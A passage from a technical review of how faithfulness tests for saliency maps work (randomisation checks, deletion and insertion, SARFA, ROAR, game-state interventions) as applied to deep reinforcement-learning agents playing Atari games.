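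Even if both arguments hold, the distractor version of Custom Pong allows a useful test. Agents trained on it have little reason to act on the second ball, but their lower layers may still detect it because it looks much like the first. Randomising the upper layers would remove what the agents learned about ignoring the second ball, so a faithful method should then give that ball a larger share than before. If the lower layers still respond to both balls but the share stays the same, the method is probably insensitive to the upper layers.

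The arguments also do not explain the strongest evidence against LRP, the nearly identical maps that Sixt and colleagues got for a classifier's cat and dog outputs. That result involved no randomisation, so neither noisy gradients nor the survival of the lower layers can account for it. Binder and colleagues give good reasons not to rank methods by SSIM, but they do not show that every LRP rule depends on the later layers.

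Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should change when the weights do, but they would use the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on a method's maps. In the version published in 2023, they also advise against judging methods by any single test, and say that tests that hide parts of the input are imperfect too. They also object that a partly random network is unlike any network that people would use. This objection is weaker for agents if the whole network is random, because every agent starts training in that state.

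### Averaging the maps and reversing the order

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) with two new versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, which they had first presented in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Weber and Lapuschkin worked on both the critique and the repairs.

Smooth MPRT removes some of the noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise ε to the input N times, computes a map for each noisy copy with both the trained network f and the randomised network f̂, and compares the two averages:

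$$q = \text{SSIM}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x+\varepsilon_n; f),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x+\varepsilon_n; \hat f)\right)$$

Both averages use the same noisy copies. Hedström and colleagues tried values of N from 1 to 300 and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that. They also randomised the network from the layer nearest the input upwards, so that no learned lower layers could pass on their usual response.

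The experiment tested seven saliency methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 1,000 photographs. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse, because their maps before and after randomisation became more alike. It hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP with the z⁺ rule, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

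The methods with the noisiest maps lost some of their advantage, which supports Binder and colleagues. But about nine tenths of the largest gap remained, and averaging more than 50 copies would probably not remove much more of it. Most of this gap must therefore have another cause, unless averaging leaves a kind of noise that more copies would not remove.

For gradient saliency, the smooth test also changes the method being tested. A gradient map averaged over noisy inputs is a SmoothGrad map, so the result describes SmoothGrad better than it describes the single gradient. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that noisiness may be a real property of a method, which a test should not remove. Gradient and SmoothGrad profiles of the same agent can differ, as they do in Breakout, and a test that makes the two methods nearly identical cannot help a researcher choose between them.

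The order of randomisation had a more visible effect than the averaging. In a separate comparison without the added noise, Hedström and colleagues randomised both classifiers in each direction. Accuracy fell to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, as soon as they had randomised one layer from either end. SSIM fell faster when they worked from the bottom up, and the methods differed less. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule clearly responded to the weights in this direction, though they had hardly seemed to from the top down. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

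To see why, they computed LRP maps for layers inside the network and for its output. Randomising the first layer changed both kinds of map, whereas randomising the last layer changed only the output map, and by less. This fits Binder and colleagues' account, in which the learned lower layers keep the maps stable.

But starting at the bottom makes the test much easier for a method that ignores the later layers. A method that uses only the first layer's filters would pass as soon as that layer was randomised. LRP rules whose maps converge should do well too, because those maps depend mainly on the layers nearest the input. The improvement that Hedström and colleagues found is therefore expected if the maps converge, so it is not evidence against convergence.

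The order of randomisation should depend on the question. Randomising from the first layer up can reveal an edge detector, which uses no weights. Testing whether a profile reflects the actions that an agent prefers requires randomising the output layer alone. The three alternative profiles of Beylier and colleagues would fail that test but pass one that began at the first layer.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

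Efficient MPRT avoids both the order of layers and the comparison of individual pixels. It randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the maps become more complex, on the assumption that a random network will spread its saliency less neatly than a trained one. The measure of complexity is the entropy of a histogram. One sorts the pixel scores into B bins and calculates the fraction p_i of pixels in each bin:

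$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if all the pixels are in one bin, and highest if they are spread evenly over all the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise,

$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

where a higher value is better. Take a map of 100 pixels and four bins. With the trained network, 90 pixels are in the lowest bin and 10 in the highest, which gives an entropy of 0.325. With the random network, 70 pixels are in the lowest bin and 10 in each of the others, which gives 0.940. The relative rise is (0.940 − 0.325)/0.325, or about 1.9. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins.

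This deals with the problem of random maps. If a method fills its maps with random numbers, their entropy is high both before and after randomisation, so q is about zero. q is also zero for an edge detector, because its map does not change. The test takes little compute, since it needs only two maps per input.

However, the histogram does not record where the pixels are. If the trained agent's saliency map has ten bright pixels on the ball and the random agent's has ten equally bright pixels on the displayed score, the two histograms are identical and q is zero. Yet the ball's share of the saliency has dropped from 100% to 0%. The test therefore misses the kind of change that matters most for an attention profile.

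The formula also gives methods with simple maps an advantage. With 100 bins, the entropy cannot exceed log 100, which is 4.61 with natural logarithms. A method whose trained maps have an entropy of 2 can therefore reach a q of at most 1.3, compared with 0.15 for a method whose trained maps have an entropy of 4. Hedström and colleagues consider it a strength that q accounts for each method's initial complexity, because this makes methods and networks easier to compare. But it may also favour clean maps over speckled ones, which is the opposite of SSIM's bias.

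The assumption that a random network gives more complex maps is doubtful for games. Random weights can leave a uniform background with no gradient saliency, as the one-filter network of Adebayo and colleagues shows, and such a map has low entropy. If training then makes the agent sensitive to empty areas where a shot might appear, the trained map is more complex than the random one. A faithful method would then get a negative q because it correctly recorded what training had changed.

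### The rankings and the reliability of the tests

Hedström and colleagues compared ten saliency methods, plus random scores as a control, under the original and the efficient test. Besides VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they used small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The methods were:

- the gradient with its sign, its absolute value, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients
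- GradientSHAP, which averages gradients along the way from randomly chosen reference inputs
- guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM
- LRP with the ε-rule in every layer, and LRP with the z⁺ rule in every layer.

The rankings differed greatly between the two tests. Guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had placed below the gradient and SmoothGrad, moved above both under the efficient test. No method came first on every combination of network and images, and the differences were small. Random scores consistently did worse under the efficient test than under the original one, as they should, but in some cases LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

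All ten methods responded to randomisation to some degree, so they all pass if the test is only whether the weights affect the maps. Hedström and colleagues still judged all ten to be poor in absolute terms, because no method's maps became as complex as random scores, even when the network was fully random. That standard seems too strict, since a random network still responds to the picture and a faithful map of it need not look like noise.

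To judge the tests themselves, Hedström and colleagues measured how consistent their verdicts were. They made small changes to the inputs or the weights, after which a reliable test should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods. They also made disruptive changes, after which the scores and the ranking should differ. They combined these results into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and repeated the procedure for four sets of saliency methods. Averaged over the four sets, the results were:

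| Network and images | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion MNIST | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Efficient MPRT had the highest score in nine of the 16 combinations of task and set of methods, and Smooth MPRT had the highest in the other seven. But many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and each repair did worse than the original test in four combinations. Efficient MPRT's advantage is clearest on MNIST and almost absent on photographs.

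These scores don't measure the effect of randomisation order, because Hedström and colleagues used fully random networks for all three tests to get the single number the procedure needs from each. The scores also measure consistency rather than correctness. A test that always preferred simple maps could give very consistent rankings without measuring whether the maps are faithful.

The results may not carry over to agents, because all the networks tested were image classifiers. The agents of Beylier and colleagues are closer in size to the small MNIST networks than to VGG-16, and their frames also have plain backgrounds, which might favour the efficient test. But Hedström and colleagues warn that the test's results may vary with object size. The same saliency method could therefore score quite differently on a Pong frame with a ball of a few pixels than on a Breakout frame with a wall of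 bricks, even if it were equally faithful to both agents.

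## Testing a method by removing the inputs it ranks highest

A deletion test changes the input to a trained network without changing the network itself. If a saliency method ranks the ball's pixels highest, removing them should change the agent's output more than removing other pixels. This is closer to a test of faithfulness than randomising the network, because it compares the saliency scores with the network's behaviour. But removing a pixel means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can change which method scores best.

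### Deletion and insertion

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trace the test to the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. It works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for an input and sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixel, or a small group of pixels, with a reference value such as black, and record the network's output.
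3. Replace the next pixel without restoring the first, and continue for L steps.
4. Average the fall in output over the steps and then over all the inputs.

In symbols, the result is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k replacements, f is the output, and the angle brackets stand for the average over inputs. A high value means that the output fell early, which counts in the method's favour. One can also start with the lowest-scored pixels, and then a small fall is better.

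An insertion test instead starts with every pixel set to the reference value and restores the highest-scored pixels first. The output should rise quickly, so a large area under the curve is a good result.

The two tests can disagree when objects carry the same information, as the ball and the opponent's paddle do in Custom Pong. Suppose an agent's output is the larger of two inputs, one for the ball and one for the paddle, and both equal 1. Deleting the ball alone leaves the output at 1, and the output falls only when the paddle is deleted too. Starting with both deleted, restoring the ball alone brings the output back to 1. A ranking with the ball first and the paddle last therefore does badly on deletion but perfectly on insertion.

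Both tests use only the order of the pixels. Two maps that rank the pixels identically get the same result, even if one gives the ball 60% of the saliency and the other gives it 98%, so a perfect result would not validate the percentages in an attention profile. Tomsett and colleagues also examined a measure that uses the size of the scores. It replaces one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's score with the change in output.

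### How the reference value picks the winner

The made-up agent y = 3·ball + 1·paddle + 0.5·bricks illustrates the problem. Its output in the frame (0.2, 1, 1) is 2.1. The table gives the output after each of three removals.

| Order of removal | Methods that give this order | Replaced by 0 | Replaced by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, paddle, bricks | Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP with the w² rule | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
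| Paddle, ball, bricks | Perturbation with zero, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 | 1.1, 0.5, 0 | 2.1, 4.5, 4.5 |

With a reference value of 0, removing the paddle first changes the output by 1.0 and removing the ball first changes it by 0.6, so the gradient's ranking, which puts the ball first, scores worse. With a reference value of 1, removing the ball first changes the output by 2.4, while removing the paddle first doesn't change it because the paddle's brightness is already 1. The gradient's ranking now scores better, although the agent, frame and rankings are the same.

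This verdict counts a rise in the output the same as a fall. The AOPC formula counts a rise as a negative fall, so the gradient's ranking would lose both times under it. For an agent, there is little reason to penalise rises. A shot falling towards the player matters a great deal, and erasing it may well raise the agent's estimate of its future score.

The perturbation method that sets inputs to zero does well when the test also sets them to zero, because the first step of the test repeats the measurement that produced the method's scores. Binder and colleagues found that LRP beat plain gradients in a test that used blurred patches, but a different reference value might have changed the ranking.

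### Why agents are harder to test than classifiers

The output of a classifier for "dog" concerns one question, whether the picture shows a dog. A Q-value combines two things: how good the current state is, and how much better or worse one action is than the others. Suppose an agent gives these Q-values to its three actions:

| | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
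| Displayed score removed | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Ball removed | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

Removing the displayed score lowers the Q-value of "up" by 4, while removing the ball lowers it by only 0.2. A deletion test on that Q-value therefore favours methods that rank the displayed score first. But the agent still moves up when the displayed score is removed, and it stays where it is when the ball is removed.

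Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, separate the two by also testing an estimate of the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average over all actions:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where n is the number of actions. In the example, the advantage of "up" is 0.17 in the full frame and stays at 0.17 without the displayed score, but it drops to 0 without the ball.

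A researcher can run the test on recorded frames and look at one decision at a time, but some decisions matter more than others. In Breakout, a wrong move just before the ball lands loses a life, while a wrong move as the ball rises may do no harm. The researcher can instead let the agent play with the pixels removed and measure how much its score drops. But a changed action leads to different frames, so the saliency methods are no longer tested on the same inputs.

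In *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) tested two Breakout agents by blacking out up to 10% of the pixels at every step, starting with those ranked highest. For the better agent, removing the top 0.5% of pixels according to LRP cut the score to a twentieth, while plain gradients needed 1.5%. Removing the pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest never cut the score that far, because SmoothGrad mostly marked empty background that was already black, so the deletion left the frame unchanged. These results support LRP only slightly, because Helmboldt played a single episode per setting. Also, when deleted pixels are replaced with black, a method gets no credit for marking black background, even if the agent would react to something appearing there.

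### SARFA and the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a perturbation method around the difference between a good state and a good action. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it greatly lowers the value of the position, so methods that measure the change in a Q-value or state value mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn doesn't change the value of the bishop move but makes a different move better, so a method that measures the change in the whole policy marks the pawn as important.

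Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), tries to avoid both results. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the share of the chosen action â falls when a feature is removed, which changes the state from s to s′:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If all the Q-values fall by the same amount, as they roughly do without the white queen, Δp is zero. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions before and after the removal, and measures the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the shares are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a term K that shrinks as D grows:

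$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean, S, is low if either term is low. In the three-action example, S is exactly 0 for the displayed score. For the ball, Δp is 0.058 and K is almost 1, so S is about 0.11.

SARFA scores depend on the scale of the reward. If every Q-value in the example were ten times as large, the agent would choose the same actions, but the ball's score would rise from 0.11 to about 0.73. This makes scores hard to compare between games or between agents trained with different reward scales.

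SARFA's treatment of the pawn is also debatable. If the pawn keeps the alternative move from being better, it is arguably part of the reason the program chose the bishop. SARFA gives such features a low score by design, which suits someone who wants to follow the plan behind a move better than someone who wants to know why the agent rejected other moves.

Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 experienced players, who solved 72% of them with SARFA maps and 57% without any map. On another 100 puzzles, SARFA was better than two earlier perturbation methods at picking out the pieces that three experts considered important. The maps are therefore useful to chess players, but as Huber and colleagues point out, agreement with experts does not show that the maps are faithful to the agent.

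### Five perturbation methods on four games

Huber and colleagues describe their study as the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are to an agent. They trained a DQN agent on each of four games: Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played the last two named here very differently, well in Breakout and badly in Frostbite. The study covers five methods:

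- Occlusion sensitivity covers a small square with one colour and measures how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.
- Noise sensitivity is their name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which adds up the squared changes in all the outputs.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and scores each pixel by the Q-values that the agent produced when that pixel was visible.
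- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the patches that remain.
- SARFA scores were computed with small black circles as the perturbation.

The researchers first randomised the networks from the output layer down, using 1,000 frames per game. Most of the maps changed clearly, but the noise sensitivity maps hardly depended on the output layer. To find out why, they altered the method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the Q-value of the chosen action, instead of all the outputs together, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. They think the original formula picks up a general disturbance in the outputs instead of a change in the agent's preference.

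This repair would not work for Beylier and colleagues' perturbation profile as it stands, because the 512-unit layer it uses has no output that corresponds to the chosen action.

LIME's maps changed by two measures of similarity but not by a third, which compares the directions of edges. LIME uses the same patches for every map of a frame, so the patches' borders stay in place whatever the network does. Huber and colleagues reasonably did not count the third result against LIME.

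For the second part, they used insertion and left out deletion because it is so similar to how perturbation methods compute their scores. They started from fully covered frames, using both black frames and frames of random brightness, and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They measured both the Q-value and the advantage of the chosen action. Before the comparison, they searched 4,918 combinations of settings for those that did well on insertion. This gives every method a fair chance, but the results partly reflect how well a method can be tuned to this test.

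The averages for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better, include two variants that they added later to check the effect of the colour:

| | Q-value, black frame | Q-value, random frame | Advantage, black frame | Advantage, random frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
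| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches has the best Q-value result on black frames but does worse than a map of random numbers on random frames. Using grey patches instead reverses this. SARFA shows the same pattern for the advantage. Random brightness averages to a medium grey, which may be why grey patches do better on random frames. Using insertion instead of deletion has therefore not removed the circularity, since a method still does best when its perturbation resembles the one in the test.

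The Q-value results are also hard to interpret. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by that of the full frame, so every curve ends at 1. If the area is the average height of the curve, which fits the numbers, a result of 3.08 means that the agent valued many partly covered frames far above the full frame. Restoring pixels then has some effect other than returning the agent to its normal judgement, and it's unclear why a higher number should be better.

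The results also vary widely. The standard deviation of that 3.08 is 3.2. LIME did best on most of the measures in Breakout, but in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps narrowly beat all the tuned methods on the advantage with random frames.

Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a method based on whether they want to explain the agent's choice of action or its estimate of the state, and on which kind of perturbation is meaningful in the game. SARFA worked best for actions, and occlusion and RISE were better suited to the state. In Ms. Pac-Man, covering an object with black deletes it because the background is black, so this perturbation fits questions about whether an object's presence matters.

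None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected for Ms. Pac-Man highlighted the displayed score, while maps from all the other methods frequently did. This fits the idea that the extra saliency on the score in Custom Pong comes from the agent's value estimate. But the study did not include gradient saliency, SmoothGrad or LRP, so its results cannot be used to rank the methods behind Beylier and colleagues' profiles.

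### How consistent the tests are

Tomsett and colleagues examined these removal tests using one image classifier and 10,000 small photographs. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, replacing pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. Two of the methods, gradient size and deep Taylor decomposition, resemble those used for attention profiles. Deep Taylor decomposition is closely related to LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. When they replaced the highest-scored pixels first, these two methods tied using the average colour, and the gradient did better using random colours. When they replaced the lowest-scored pixels first, deep Taylor decomposition did better using either replacement.

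Even the edge detector was among the best methods when the lowest-scored pixels were removed first. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those over with an average colour destroys little information. Painting over an edge with one colour doesn't destroy much either, because the outline remains at a different contrast. The same could happen in a game, where a ball painted grey would still be visible on a black screen.

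To find out whether a test ranks the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, so α is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. Researchers often consider values under 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48. Excluding the edge detector, which the tests ranked more consistently than the real methods, lowered the highest value to 0.37.

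This matters less for an attention profile than for a single map, because a profile is an average over frames, and averages over 10,000 photographs were very stable. But a typical profile uses only 50 frames, so the method that scores best could still depend on which frames the researcher picked. Tomsett and colleagues say they have shown that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

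A test may give more consistent results if it doesn't remove any inputs. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and measured the share of positive saliency that fell on those two. For one classifier, consistency (α) reached 0.88 when the classes were easy to tell apart and 0.71 on the full range of ImageNet classes, but for a smaller classifier it stayed below 0.6. No saliency method did well on all the measures they derived from the mosaics, and they note that a map with a single bright pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score on the share of positive saliency.

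### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A network's output may also change because the network has never seen a picture damaged in this way. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still in the damaged photographs, but the first classifier couldn't use it.

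ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", computes saliency maps for all the training and test images, replaces the highest-scored pixels in each image, and trains a new network from scratch. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better the ranking. A test on artificial data used 16 features, only four of them informative, and a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the bad ranking look reasonably good, but with retraining, accuracy held steady until the 12 useless features were gone.

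On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random. This small change in the code had a large effect, which is another reason to report exactly how one computed a SmoothGrad profile.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one that produced the maps. This is a serious weakness when the test is applied to agents. If a researcher erased the ball from Custom Pong and trained a new agent, it could learn to read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and play well. The ROAR result would then make the ball look unimportant, even if the original agent had followed nothing else. The test would also take a lot of computation, because it would need a separate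 saliency map for every frame of the new agent's training, and there can be millions of frames.

A fixed reference value can cause problems even after retraining. If a ball on a grey screen is replaced with black pixels, the new agent can still see exactly where the ball was. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that several studies found problems with fixed values, and that a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which changes how pixels are replaced, followed in 2022.

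Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both tests. In the version they presented at a workshop in 2026, they blurred nine kinds of map, including random maps and edge maps, before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81.

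The likely reason is the shape of the removed region. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels in each bird photograph, a retrained classifier still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed half of each photograph as a single random rectangle, accuracy was only 28%. The network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. By ROAR's standard, a random rectangle is therefore a much better explanation than random pixels, even though it contains no information about any network.

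If this carries over to game frames, retraining would score the diffuse maps of gradient and perturbation methods higher than the sharper maps of LRP, regardless of which were more faithful. One precaution is to blur all the maps to about the same smoothness before comparing them, and to include random rectangles of the same total area as a baseline.

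## Testing the conclusion by changing the game

A researcher can test whether a DQN agent relies on the bricks in Breakout by changing the bricks, letting the agent play, and seeing whether its score drops. They don't have to establish which saliency method is best first. The test addresses a single claim about particular agents, and because its result doesn't depend on saliency scores, it can contradict any saliency method. The frames can also look more natural than those in a deletion test. If the researcher changes the state of the game instead of painting over pixels, the game draws a complete frame with no blur or grey patches.

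However, the result applies only to the claim tested, so a saliency method that is accurate about the bricks may still be wrong about the displayed score.

### Few claims get tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen argued for such experiments in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims treat salient areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Only three (6.5%) come with further evidence. Beylier and colleagues round this to 7% and describe it as the share of claims that experiments had verified, but the survey counts claims that someone had tested or backed with more evidence, whatever the outcome.

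Only two of the three tests changed the game. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so in one test they placed an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent didn't collect it. The third test consisted of more runs of a Seaquest agent, which mostly died of suffocation. This supported the claim that it had not learned to surface for oxygen.

The percentage also depends on whether we count claims or papers. A single paper made 17 of the 46 claims and tested none of them, while two of the 11 papers (18%) tested at least one claim. That is still low, and some of the claims would be hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this.

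To avoid such claims, Atrey, Clary and Jensen recommend that researchers always state which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. Each part then gives researchers something to check. For example, one untested claim in the survey, from Greydanus and colleagues, is that their Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent. Researchers could test this by giving the agent an opponent that moves differently.

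### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran their own tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar and computed three kinds of map: gradient saliency, the local-blur saliency of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency, which masks one object at a time.

They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as blurring, alters pixels without altering the game. A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the concept of interest. For example, a tunnel through the bricks is still a tunnel after the wall has moved sideways. A "fat-hand" change alters more than the researcher intended. For instance, moving an enemy closer might also block the agent's escape route, and the agent could then be reacting to the enemy's new position or to the blocked route.

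The Breakout experiment tested the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Greydanus and colleagues had seen saliency appear at the tunnel in blur-based maps, and *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) interpreted a cloud of relevance above the bricks in the same way. Two methods therefore supported the idea, but only for tunnels in the places where the agents had dug them.

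The saliency on the tunnel weakened when Atrey, Clary and Jensen shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still wasn't a mirror image of the original. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels in general.

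However, this experiment only compared saliency maps with each other and did not measure whether the agent still sent the ball into the tunnel. An agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on one side would also produce uneven saliency, and its maps would be correct. A test of the aiming itself would count how often the ball enters the moved tunnel and compare this with how often it hits the same place in an unbroken wall.

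### Changing the displayed score

In Amidar, the player travels along a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. This suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, perhaps by memorising which action goes with which score. Atrey, Clary and Jensen changed the displayed score in four ways, over the first 1,000 steps of a game. They then measured how far the agent's reward and the saliency on the score each moved away from their normal course, and correlated the two differences:

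| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5–20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

The paper reports that only one of the four correlations for object saliency is significant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even the largest correlation in the table, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The p-values are also too low, because successive steps of a game are not independent. When an agent died early, the analysis set its saliency to zero and froze its reward for the remaining steps, which could create some correlation by itself.

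The agent's reward changed in all four conditions, usually because it died earlier, so the displayed score did matter, as the maps had indicated. But saliency on the score followed nearly the same course in all of them, whether the change harmed the agent's play a little or a lot. An attention profile could therefore show that an agent uses the score, but not how it uses it or how badly it would play if the score were wrong.

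### Moving the enemies

While watching the Amidar maps, Atrey, Clary and Jensen thought enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. They measured five enemies' saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again. If they were right, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated.

| Map | Correlation in recorded play | Correlation after moving enemies |
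|---|---|---|
| Object saliency | −0.28 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation saliency | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for every enemy |

(For object saliency, one printed correlation is −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03, so the table treats it as a misprint.)

They conclude that an enemy's saliency is essentially unrelated to its distance from the player. This is fair for object saliency, where the correlations have mixed signs, but not for perturbation saliency, where all five correlations in recorded play are negative and highly significant. A researcher who used only perturbation saliency would have found moderate support for the impression that the agent attends more to nearby enemies. Part of this correlation may come from the method, because blurring an enemy next to the player also blurs the player.

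Moving the enemies mostly removed the relationship. In the perturbation maps, only one enemy still had a significant negative correlation (p = 0.01). That enemy had the most data, so a weak effect is possible. But with ten tests across the object and perturbation maps, at least one result this significant would appear by chance about 10% of the time. The zeros for gradient saliency have p-values of zero, which an ordinary regression with no slope cannot produce, so they are better treated as missing results than as evidence.

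The agent may still be good at avoiding nearby enemies, since this experiment, too, measured only how saliency changed when the game was changed. Atrey, Clary and Jensen conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. They support that conclusion well, though their experiments are better at showing that an interpretation of the maps is wrong than at showing what the agents do.

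### Recolouring the bricks

Beylier and colleagues measured play directly. Their profiles suggested that DQN and QR-DQN agents rely on Breakout's bricks much more than A2C and PPO agents do. They changed the colour of the bricks and calculated the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

where each r is an average over 10 games. If an agent normally scores 400 and scores 20 with recoloured bricks, Δr is −0.95. They tested ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps.

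With recoloured bricks, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training, which means these agents lost almost all of their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the displayed score and the wall above it, which cover about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms, so the number of altered pixels can't explain why DQN and QR-DQN lost reward.

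The result agrees with the profiles and is much stronger evidence than another saliency map would be. But neither change affected anything that A2C and PPO agents supposedly depend on. These agents tolerated both changes, so they might just be more tolerant of altered screens than DQN agents. Recolouring the ball would help test this, because a large enough change to the ball should hurt A2C and PPO agents if they depend on it as their profiles suggest.

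### Changing the replay buffer

Another experiment varied the brick share within a single algorithm, DQN, by changing the size of the replay buffer. A small buffer holds only recent experience, which makes DQN more like A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play and then discard it. When Beylier and colleagues enlarged the buffer, to as much as a million steps, the bricks' share of LRP saliency rose from about 25% to 60% and the agents became less robust to recoloured bricks, though their scores in the normal game were comparable.

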